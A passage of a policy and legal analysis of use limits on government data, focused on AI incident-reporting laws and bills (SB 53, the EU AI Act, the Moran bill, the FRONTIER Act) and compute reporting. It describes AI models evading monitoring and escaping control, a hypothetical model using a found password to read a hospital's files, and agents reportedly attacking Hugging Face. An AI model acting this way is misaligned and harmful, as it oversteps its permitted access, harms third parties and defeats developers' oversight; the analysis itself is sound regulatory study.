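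Simmons (2017) replied in *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* that none of five possible foundations in Fourth Amendment law, including Kerr's idea of a continuing seizure, could support most such limits. He also thought the limits were bad policy, because courts and legislatures that rely on them will be less inclined to restrict collection, and the government will end up holding vast amounts of private data.

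Simmons's legal objection does not affect section 6103 or CIRCIA, because a legislature can restrict use whether or not the Constitution requires it. His policy objection is harder to dismiss, since the FBI could not have searched Richman's files in 2025 if it had deleted them in 2021. But a tax office has to collect addresses, and an accident regulator needs to know which factory had the accident, so a use limit is often the only practical limit on such data.

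Kerr had reached a similar view about surveillance in Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, arguing that the law should allow fairly wide collection but regulate use and disclosure much more strictly. He recognized that officials might disobey, and imagined a government database that helps solve hundreds of crimes but that an employee also uses to follow his wife around the Washington metro.

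Strict limits have drawbacks when courts do enforce them. Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a version of Kerr's rule in *State v. Mansor* (2018). Police investigating a baby's death had a warrant for the father's internet searches on the day it happened, but examined years of his computer activity. The court threw out the convictions. A limit on searching can also hurt defendants. *Search Warrants for Digital Speech* (Folberg, 2020) points out that prosecutors have a duty to search for evidence that helps the accused, which conflicts with a rule that stops them from looking. A drafter can allow a separate team to search for such evidence and give it only to the defence.

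The court in *Richman v. United States* took a more moderate approach than Kerr. It allowed the government to reuse old files in a new investigation if a judge first issued a new warrant. This seems the better rule for most reporting regimes because it keeps the decision away from the agency that wants the data but still allows reuse in some serious cases.

The tax and Richman cases show that courts can enforce a use limit, but both breaches left unusually good evidence. One involved tens of thousands of records moving between agencies, and the other came up in the prosecution of a famous defendant. A single search by one official is much harder to detect. In 1943 the Secret Service obtained names from the census, and the public did not learn of it until 2007. That disclosure was legal, but an illegal one could have stayed hidden just as long. Nobody knows what share of breaches are discovered,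 so a low number of known breaches is poor evidence that a limit is working.

### A short audit

An auditor needs records from both the sender and the recipient, and should not work for either.

| What to request | What to compare | What suggests a breach |
|---|---|---|
| All requests and replies | The number of records sent with the number that passed each legal check | A large gap: only 4,594 of the 47,289 addresses sent to ICE had passed an address match, according to FedScoop |
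| A random sample of requests | The required fields with what the law says they must contain | Placeholder text, or the same reason for every person |
| The recipients' names and assignments | Each recipient with the cases they work on | One employee receiving thousands of files |
| Access logs | The date of each search with the dates the case opened and closed | A search with no open case behind it |
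| A list of all copies and products made from the data | The list with deletion certificates, backups and contractors' systems | A copy that is missing from the list |
| Enforcement actions after the transfer | People in the transferred file with similar people outside it | A rise only among people in the file |

The sample does not need to be large. If 5% of requests are defective, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are defective, the chance falls to 63%, and the auditor would need about 300 requests to raise it to 95%.

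An auditor who compares arrest rates after a transfer should also compare them before it. Suppose that in the six months after a transfer, ICE arrests 2% of the people whose addresses it received and 1% of the people whose addresses it requested but did not receive. The difference might only mean that people who file tax returns have stable addresses and are easier to find. If the rates were already 2% and 1% in the six months before the transfer, the transfer probably changed little. If both were 1%, the auditor should pull the arrest files and find out where the officers got each address.

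## Use limits in AI incident reporting

Governments have begun to require the developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from its developer's control. California's law and the EU's AI Act restrict who may see these reports, but they leave officials largely free to use a report against the company that filed it. A bill in the US Congress would restrict that use, but its exception for risks to national security and public safety could cover nearly every report.

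### California's law and its neighbours

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

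The law exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain one from the state through a records request. But the law doesn't list permitted uses of the reports or bar their use as evidence. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the reporting section doesn't stop her from building a case on the developer's own report.

The Attorney General or the Office may also send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the law places no conditions on the recipient. A federal agency that gets a report this way can use it for anything its own statutes allow. The state exemption does not bind that agency either, so if someone requested the report under the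 federal Freedom of Information Act, the developer would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information.

SB 53 also leaves out most near misses. Losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stolen, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If engineers stop an escaping model before it hurts anyone, the developer may therefore not have to report it. If the developer reports the escape anyway, the report may not be kept secret, because the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. Britain's 1974 safety Act treats voluntary reports in much the same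 way.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. Federal legislation could displace these state laws.

### Complying with California by reporting to Washington

Under SB 53's deeming provision, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard instead is deemed to comply with California's reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California.

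This saves developers from reporting the same incident twice. But the Office compares only the reporting standards, and doesn't have to consider whether the federal text protects a report as well as California's does. Once a developer reports only to the federal government, California's rules on secrecy and transfers no longer apply, because the state has no report to protect. Who may see the report and how they may use it then depend on the federal text. If the Office designated a guidance document, the developer might have no protection stronger than an assurance.

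A better provision would add a second condition, that the federal law protects reports at least as well as the state law does.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, which apply to different companies.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems, is five days.

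Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet.

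Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules for both. Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The deletion rule implies a purpose limit, but Article 78 does not expressly forbid other uses while an authority still has the data. It also lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and preserves people's duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements.

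Neither article bars the use of reports in enforcement. The AI Office receives the developer's report and can investigate and recommend fines, which the Commission can set at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 73 goes further and requires the national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. A European developer must therefore assume that its report may start a case against it.

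### What the Moran bill would forbid

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026 (GovInfo, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9477 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026, sponsor's copy). Those developers would have seven days to report several kinds of activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, and dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or weapons.

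The bill also covers near misses. A developer must report a serious incident that was likely to happen but was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" the developer had in place. This is probably the most useful category, since an agency would rarely hear of a near miss from anyone else.

In return, subsection (d) of the bill exempts the information from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and provides that a developer doesn't give up trade secrets or legal privilege by reporting. It also sets out two bars in paragraph (4).

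The first, in (4)(A), protects documents. Nobody may introduce a report as evidence, demand it in discovery or "otherwise" use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same applies to anything the developer created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. This follows CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents, including its narrow "sole purpose" test.

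The second, in (4)(B), protects information by barring federal, state and local governments from using a developer's submission to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Moran's bill omits the word "solely", which appears in CIRCIA's version of this bar. The omission favours developers, though a later clause preserves cases that rest on independent evidence.

Moran's bill also lacks CIRCIA's clause letting regulators draw on reports when they write new rules. Read literally, (4)(B) could stop an agency from using a report to write a rule for all AI developers, because that rule would also regulate the developer that filed the report.

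Officials may use a report for any purpose that the bill doesn't forbid, whereas CIRCIA allows only the uses it lists. This difference matters most for agencies that neither regulate nor prosecute.

### The exceptions

Three exceptions in (4)(C) apply to both bars.

The first exception preserves any use of the information by the Secretary or another agency "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The risk doesn't have to be serious or imminent, and no one outside the agency has to agree that it exists. The bill covers only models that the Secretary has found could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, so almost every report will describe a risk of this kind. On the broadest reading, the exception leaves very little of the ban on regulation.

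A court would probably look for a narrower reading, because otherwise (4)(B) would serve little purpose. The words "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" fit measures that reduce a danger, such as an order to repair a flaw or a warning to other developers, better than they fit a fine for past carelessness. Europe's aviation regulation distinguishes similarly between punishment and safety measures. But an agency could reply that fines prevent risks through deterrence.

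The exception helps in one respect, because it covers only an "agency". The bill takes that term from the Administrative Procedure Act, where it means a federal body other than Congress or the courts. State regulators and private plaintiffs therefore can't rely on the exception.

The second exception lets the government use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. The Secretary can impose up to $2 million for each day of a violation. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March and reports it 30 days later, it is 23 days late and could owe up to:

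23 × $2,000,000 = $46 million.

A developer that has missed the deadline for reporting an incident may be tempted not to report it at all, because the report has to give the date of discovery and would be the main evidence of the delay. A cap on the penalty for developers that come forward late would reduce this temptation.

This exception would also make SB 53's deeming provision harder to enforce. A developer that chose to follow Moran's bill and then failed to meet it would also violate California law. But (4)(B) bars states from using what the developer submitted to bring an enforcement action, and the exception allows only enforcement of the federal requirements, so California would have to argue that it was enforcing those requirements through its own law.

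The third exception preserves anyone's liability for the incident if it can be established from information "obtained independently of the report". This wording deals with leads more clearly than CIRCIA does. If a regulator reads the report and then demands the server logs it mentions, the developer can argue that the regulator did not obtain them independently. But the bill does not specify who has to prove whether information was obtained independently. In *Kastigar*, the Supreme Court put that burden on the prosecution, and a drafter who wants the protection to work should do the same.

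The Secretary can also subpoena a developer's records to check whether it has complied. The protections cover information "submitted" under the bill, but it is unclear whether that includes subpoenaed records. The bill could resolve this by expressly covering them.

### Whether the limits travel

Paragraph (5) lets the Secretary share reports with other agencies where appropriate. The Office of Rep. Moran presents sharing with the intelligence community and law enforcement as one of the bill's features. The use limits apply to each agency that receives the information, which is a better arrangement than SB 53's. The exceptions also apply to each agency, so each can judge for itself what prevents a risk.

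The Secretary must also tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They must be told within 30 days about any supplemental report, which a developer files when it learns more about an incident. Paragraph (5) does not bind these members, because Congress is not an "agency". Paragraph (4) would not stop one of them from describing an incident at a televised hearing, because a hearing is neither regulation nor an enforcement action.

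Some information may reach Congress without any report. Moran also co-chairs a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out why. The bill's protections would not cover what an engineer tells a member over the phone.

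### A contained escape

Suppose a developer asks a covered model to repair some software inside an isolated test environment. The model finds a stored password, reaches the developer's internal network and reads files belonging to a customer, a hospital. Engineers cut it off before it reaches the internet. Nobody had designed the test to provoke this behaviour, so the developer has to report it. In the report, the developer admits that an engineer had switched off a network filter to save time and that managers had known for three weeks.

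The table gives the likely answer for five people who want to use the report.

| Who wants it | For what | Likely answer under the Moran bill |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer regulator | To fine the developer for advertising its systems as securely isolated | No |
| An export-control office | To restrict foreign customers' access to the model | Yes, under the exception for national security |
| An intelligence agency | To find out whether a foreign government planted the password | Yes, since neither bar covers intelligence work |
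| A prosecutor | To charge the engineer | Yes, since the bars protect only the developer |
| The hospital | To sue the developer | No, but it can use other evidence |

The consumer regulator has the weakest claim. A fine for past advertising is an enforcement action that does little to make the model safer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could try to invoke public safety, but a state consumer regulator could not. The FTC could still bring the case if it had learned of the escape from a journalist or a former employee.

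The export-control office is in a much better position, partly because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The Secretary who receives the report already runs the office, so no onward transfer takes place. Limiting foreign access to the model regulates the developer, which (4)(B) forbids, but it is also a natural way to prevent a risk to national security. If the report revealed that a foreign engineer had handled restricted technology without a licence, however, a penalty would punish a past violation, and the developer could reasonably argue that (4)(B) blocks it. The same officials would then have to ignore the report when deciding on a penalty, while using it to decide whether to limit foreign access.

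The intelligence agency needs no exception, because it doesn't regulate the developer or take it to court, and the bill doesn't list permitted uses. The agency could look for signs of foreign involvement, which most people would want. It could also study how the model broke out and use the same method against someone else's systems, and the bill would not forbid that. A closed list of permitted uses would force Congress to decide whether to allow the second use.

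The bill's most serious weakness is that both bars apply only to actions against the developer, so prosecutors could use the report in a case against the engineer, subject to the ordinary rules of evidence. The people who know why an escape happened are mostly engineers, and this one would be helping to write a report that protects her employer but incriminates her. The bill also doesn't stop the company from dismissing her for what she discloses. European aviation law, by contrast, protects individuals as well.

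The hospital cannot obtain the report or use it against the developer. It can demand the server logs, which the developer would have kept anyway, and question the engineers. But it first has to learn that the model read its files, and the bill doesn't require anyone to tell it. If a contractor had built the test environment and the hospital sued that contractor instead, (4)(A) would not apply, because the case would not be "against the covered model developer". The developer's report could then be disclosed in that lawsuit.

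### The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel

A second bill, H.R. 9925, has more support but protects reports less. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers of the largest models would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill resembles SB 53, but an incident can count even if no one is hurt. Any "loss of control" of a model counts, which probably includes the contained escape, though the bill does not define the phrase.

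Developers and members of the public could submit reports "confidentially", and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Under this disclosure restriction, a government lawyer preparing a case against the developer could qualify for access, and section 4, which sets up the reporting channel, doesn't forbid her to use the report. The section has no evidentiary bar and no clause preserving privilege.

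The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only documents that developers and their outside auditors submit under section 5. Incident reports come under section 4, so the exemption does not apply to them. This may be an oversight, since an incident report can describe a weakness that others could exploit.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers for violating section 4, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The need-to-know rule binds the Under Secretary. The section does not extend it to the states, though regulations may cover how to transmit reports securely. A report filed in Washington could therefore end up in dozens of state offices, each subject to its own state's public records law.

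A report could also lead to an order suspending a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order and would probably need the developer's own report to do so. A good use limit has to allow the report to be used this way, which is the best argument for an exception like the one in Moran's bill.

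According to the summary, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties to report catastrophic AI incidents, and its targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill displaced SB 53's reporting duty, developers would lose a state exemption from public records law without gaining a federal equivalent.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given members of Congress its own draft bill, which is not public. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises it. Developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft. Only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The summary mentions no limit on how officials may use the reports. A judge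 would presumably want to read them, so a strict bar on using them as evidence would not fit this design either.

### The four texts compared

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 78 | Moran bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
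| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Without undue delay | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Secrecy | Exempt from state records law | Duty of confidentiality | Exempt from federal, state and local records laws | Need-to-know access; no exemption for incident reports |
| Permitted uses | No list | No list | No list, but two forbidden uses | No list |
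| Onward transfer | Federal government, legislature, governor and state agencies, without use limits | Other authorities, including some outside the EU | Federal agencies, with the use limits; leaders of Congress, without them | State attorneys general who opt in, without use limits |
| Bar on enforcement | None | None | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Deletion | No rule | When no longer needed | No rule | No rule |

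Of the four, only the Moran bill would give a developer a legal reason to be frank, and the data would eventually be deleted only under the EU's Act.

### Candour or shelter

The case for protecting these reports is strongest for contained incidents. If an escaped model attacks another company, the victim will often disclose the attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems several days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, so a regulator would have heard about the incident without a report from OpenAI. If OpenAI's engineers had stopped the agents inside the company's network, there would have been no outside victim to disclose the incident.

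Developers also have to judge what to report. Under Moran's bill, a developer need not report behaviour that a test was designed to provoke if the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do once deployed. Two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether it does. If the report can be used against the company, its lawyers will tend to favour the reading that lets the company not report the incident.

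The argument against this protection is that it would benefit some of the world's most powerful companies at the expense of the people they put at risk. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under Moran's bill, the hospital in the example might never learn that a model had read its patients' files.

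The bill also protects careless and careful developers equally, because unlike the Danish and European aviation laws, it has no exception for recklessness or wilful misconduct. A company whose managers knew for three weeks that the filter was off gets the same protection as one whose system had a flaw nobody could have found. The developer is often the only source of information about its own systems, so a ban on using what it submitted may in practice rule out any penalty.

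No one has yet tested either argument on AI developers. The aviation evidence suggests that protection can increase reporting, but it mostly concerns pilots and controllers who feared for their own careers. A company facing a fine can weigh it against the cost of staying silent, and a penalty of $2 million a day should make that cost high. The evidence therefore supports protecting engineers more strongly than protecting their employers, but Moran's bill protects the employers instead.

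A few changes would meet most of the objections from both sides:

- Extend both bars to employees who contributed to the report, and forbid employers to punish them for it.
- Remove the protection where the developer acted recklessly or wilfully.
- Limit the exception for national security and public safety to protective measures, such as repairs, warnings and restrictions on access. Require the agency to record each use and its reason.
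- List the facts that every report must contain, and let anyone whose data or systems the model reached obtain those facts. Keep the stronger protection for the account of the causes.
- Give volunteered reports the same protection as compulsory ones, as CIRCIA does.

A promise to restrict the use of reports would also be easier to believe if they went to a separate office with no enforcement powers. American pilots report to NASA because NASA can't suspend their licences. Both bills would instead send reports to the Commerce Department, which controls exports and would enforce the new duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single official would receive the reports, write the rules and license the auditors.

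### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

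Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and displace only less strict state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes would give the government more sensitive information, so the lack of a use limit would matter more.

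According to the same report, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to adopt both mandatory incident reporting and liability rules for AI. Congress would then have to decide whether an injured person can use a developer's report to prove her case, or leave that question to the courts.

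## Use limits in reports on AI computing power

In a compute report, a company tells a government how much computing power it owns, rents out or has used to train an AI model. These reports rarely describe mistakes, so companies have less reason to be misleading in them than in incident reports. But many more government offices have a use for compute reports.

### What the reports contain

Governments ask about computing power because a company knows how much a training run will need before anyone can test the finished model. The figure is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can produce a more capable model without a matching rise in computing power, so some risky models may fall below any threshold.

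The table gives one reason another office might want each item. A cluster is a group of machines linked closely enough to work on one training run.

| Item | Who else might want it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Intelligence agencies, industrial-policy officials | To judge which companies are ahead, and which to subsidise |
| Size of a cluster | Energy planners | To forecast demand for electricity |
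| Location | Tax authorities | To check where a company has taxable property |
| Ownership | Competition authorities | To see whether one investor holds stakes in several rivals |
| Customers | Export-control officials | To find customers renting chips that they could not lawfully buy |

None of the schemes described below asks for all five items.

### The American attempt, 2023–2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on AI models and computing clusters. Companies developing powerful models had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone with a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for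 national defence.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, first collected the information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out. A company would have had to report if, within six months, it planned to do either of the following:

- train a model using more than 10^26 operations
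- acquire a cluster with internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

The second threshold corresponds to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the first threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

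Real training runs achieve less than the maximum. At 40% of the maximum, the run would take about 29 days. The government could therefore use a list of these clusters to identify who could train a reportable model within about a month.

After each notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover the topics in the order, but BIS could also ask about other topics, so a company could not know in advance everything it would have to reveal. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With so few companies, removing names would not have hidden who had reported.

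President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. But the survey had already produced answers, and the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause still applied to them because revoking the order did not repeal the Act. The clause sets no date for deleting information, and the revocation did not by itself require BIS to destroy anything.

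The government also kept its power to ask for this information after the order ended. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about 3D printing. A later president could order AI companies to report again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Act in force.

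### What section 705(d) protects

BIS promised to treat every answer as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act. That clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential or that the company asked the government to keep confidential. A wilful breach carries up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. A company that wilfully refuses to report faces the same maximum penalty.

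This restricts only disclosure. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration signed the 2024 proposal, so the reports would have gone to the bureau that polices chip exports. Her staff could have read a report and opened an export investigation without disclosing anything, so the restriction would not have stopped them.

It is less clear whether BIS could give a report to another agency, but the history of the clause suggests that it could. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph about information held by the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War. The paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The general clause next to it did not mention other agencies, so a court could infer that Congress had not restricted those transfers. A company could reply that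 giving a file to the Federal Trade Commission is a disclosure in any ordinary sense, and that Congress added the extra words to remove doubt. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992, decades after the price office had closed, so the deletion is probably weak evidence of what the general clause means.

Current practice also suggests that the data would be shared. BIS conducts its industry surveys at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies, and most of the surveys already include questions about export controls.

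The clause also lets the president release information if withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence covers military programmes, energy production, homeland security, space and help for foreign countries' critical infrastructure. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest money under the Act went to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition to subsidise favoured industries. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes such intervention. Both examples concern spending, but the same definition governs the release of reports, so a president could plausibly give cluster locations to energy planners.

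Section 705 does not bar the use of reported information as evidence either. Until 1970 it gave some immunity to individuals who had to testify or produce documents after claiming their right against self-incrimination. Congress then replaced provisions like this with the general immunity law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Kastigar*. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so neither law would have prevented an AI developer's report from being used against it.

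Other parts of the Act help a little. Section 705(a) requires regulations that make officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they demand information. This limits collection but does not confine officials to the stated purpose afterwards. Under the same regulations, officials must check that no other agency already has adequate data, which is a reason to share files. Section 710, whose heading appears in FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020), covers employees' use of confidential information. Such a rule is presumably aimed at officials who exploit a report for private gain, and would not obviously stop a use that their agency had approved.

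Even a strict purpose limit would have allowed many uses of the data, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined its purposes broadly. In its public announcement, BIS said the reports would help ensure that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse. In the proposal itself, it added that the government would use the reports to decide whether to stimulate development of particular types of model. A company that read only the announcement might not have realised that its reports would also be used for industrial policy.

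Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it. Subsection (a) extends the president's power to collect information for two years after the Act lapses, but subsection (d) does not specify how long the ban on disclosure lasts. The next section of the Act preserves prosecutions for offences committed before a lapse but does not clearly forbid disclosures made afterwards. The cybersecurity law of 2015 has a clause that covers such disclosures.

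### Europe's notification

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite the computing power used to train it.

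A notification must show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not map the developer's clusters or name its customers. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the most important fact in a notification will usually become public. The AI Office can separately ask for technical documentation, including the operations used, the training time and the energy consumed. Article 78 protects what the developer supplies just as it protects an incident report.

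EU energy planners have less need of these files because EU energy law separately requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. Companies fill in more forms as a result, but each office receives information under rules written for its own work.

### The FRONTIER Act's register

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the US Congress that would also require incident reports, would again set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It would count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The Under Secretary running the scheme could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

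Developers above the threshold would have to register if, over the previous 36 months, they had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has owned that much in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more. The difference is probably tolerable, since investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed American company generally have to disclose their stake already.

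The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers. The bill is unclear on whether the list would include their owners. Neither the bill's need-to-know rule nor its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers ownership statements. A competition authority could probably obtain a statement and use it to investigate an investor with stakes in two rival developers.

That use would be easy to defend, because a company can report ownership without exposing its security or research. The registration form also leaves out cluster locations, customer names and training plans. Because the bill collects less information than BIS's questionnaire, it avoids many of the disputes that the questionnaire could have caused.

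### Customers and chip locations

Other proposals would collect data for export control from the start. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain of those customers' large training runs. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report signs that a chip had gone to an unauthorized location.

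Lau and colleagues report that by December 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach parts of that bill to the annual defence bill. Some also wanted to ban Chinese companies from remotely using the most advanced American chips. On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are.

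This information is meant for export-control officials, so the risk of function creep comes from other people using it. Suppose location checks show that a company has moved 20,000 chips to a new site. A tax office could use that to challenge where the company declares its profits, and a trade official could learn about a new data centre before the company's competitors do.

Cloud companies file the reports on their customers, but the customers bear most of the consequences if the data is misused. If only the reporting company could enforce a use limit, a research institute whose training plans had reached a rival would have little recourse. The statute should therefore let customers sue as well.

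A government can gain access to location data without collecting it itself. If Nvidia keeps a record of locations from its own checks, investigators may be able to demand it by subpoena, and no promise in Nvidia's contracts would prevent that.

### One report, three rules

Suppose an American cloud company reports a cluster of 120,000 chips to an AI safety office. The law requires the report so that the office knows who could train a dangerous model. The report names three customers, including a foreign firm that rents 30,000 chips. An export-control office suspects that this firm is a front for a developer legally barred from using the chips, and asks for the report.

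| Rule | What the export-control office gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy only, as in section 705(d) | The whole report if both offices are in one agency, and possibly if they are not | It can investigate the foreign firm, the cloud company and the other two customers |
| Closed list that allows only AI safety uses | Nothing | It has to demand the facts from the cloud company under its own powers |
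| Answer about the threshold only | Confirmation that the cluster exceeds 10^20 operations per second | It knows the cluster is large, but not who rents it |

The secrecy-only clause gives the quickest result, but it also exposes two customers whom nobody suspects and lets the office use the report against the company that filed it.

The closed list protects all of them, but its wording could cause a dispute. The safety office might argue that a developer training a powerful model in secret is a safety risk, so passing on the report serves the permitted purpose. That argument is reasonable in this case, but it would be much weaker if the foreign firm were using the chips to forecast the weather. A drafter who wants to allow or forbid export-control use should therefore name it explicitly.

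The closed list also delays the investigation less than it might seem, because the export-control office already suspects a particular firm and can approach the cloud company directly. The list is a greater obstacle when the report is the only clue. If the safety office notices the suspicious customer first, a strict list would bar it from telling the export-control office.

The threshold answer protects the most and helps the least. The office could ask better questions, such as whether the foreign firm rents more than 10,000 chips. But it would not take many yes-or-no questions to reveal the underlying figure. If a cluster could have anything up to 1,024,000 chips, each question can halve the range, so ten questions narrow it to 1,000:

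1,024,000 ÷ 2^10 = 1,000.

The law could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance.

A better rule would keep the closed list and add a narrow exception. The export-control office would name the customer, the suspected violation and the facts it needs, and someone outside both offices would approve the request. The safety office would then send only that customer's entry, and could also refer a suspicious customer to the same outside official. Apart from the outside approval, these conditions are much like the ones that blocked ICE's first two bulk requests for tax addresses.

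### Whether to share more widely

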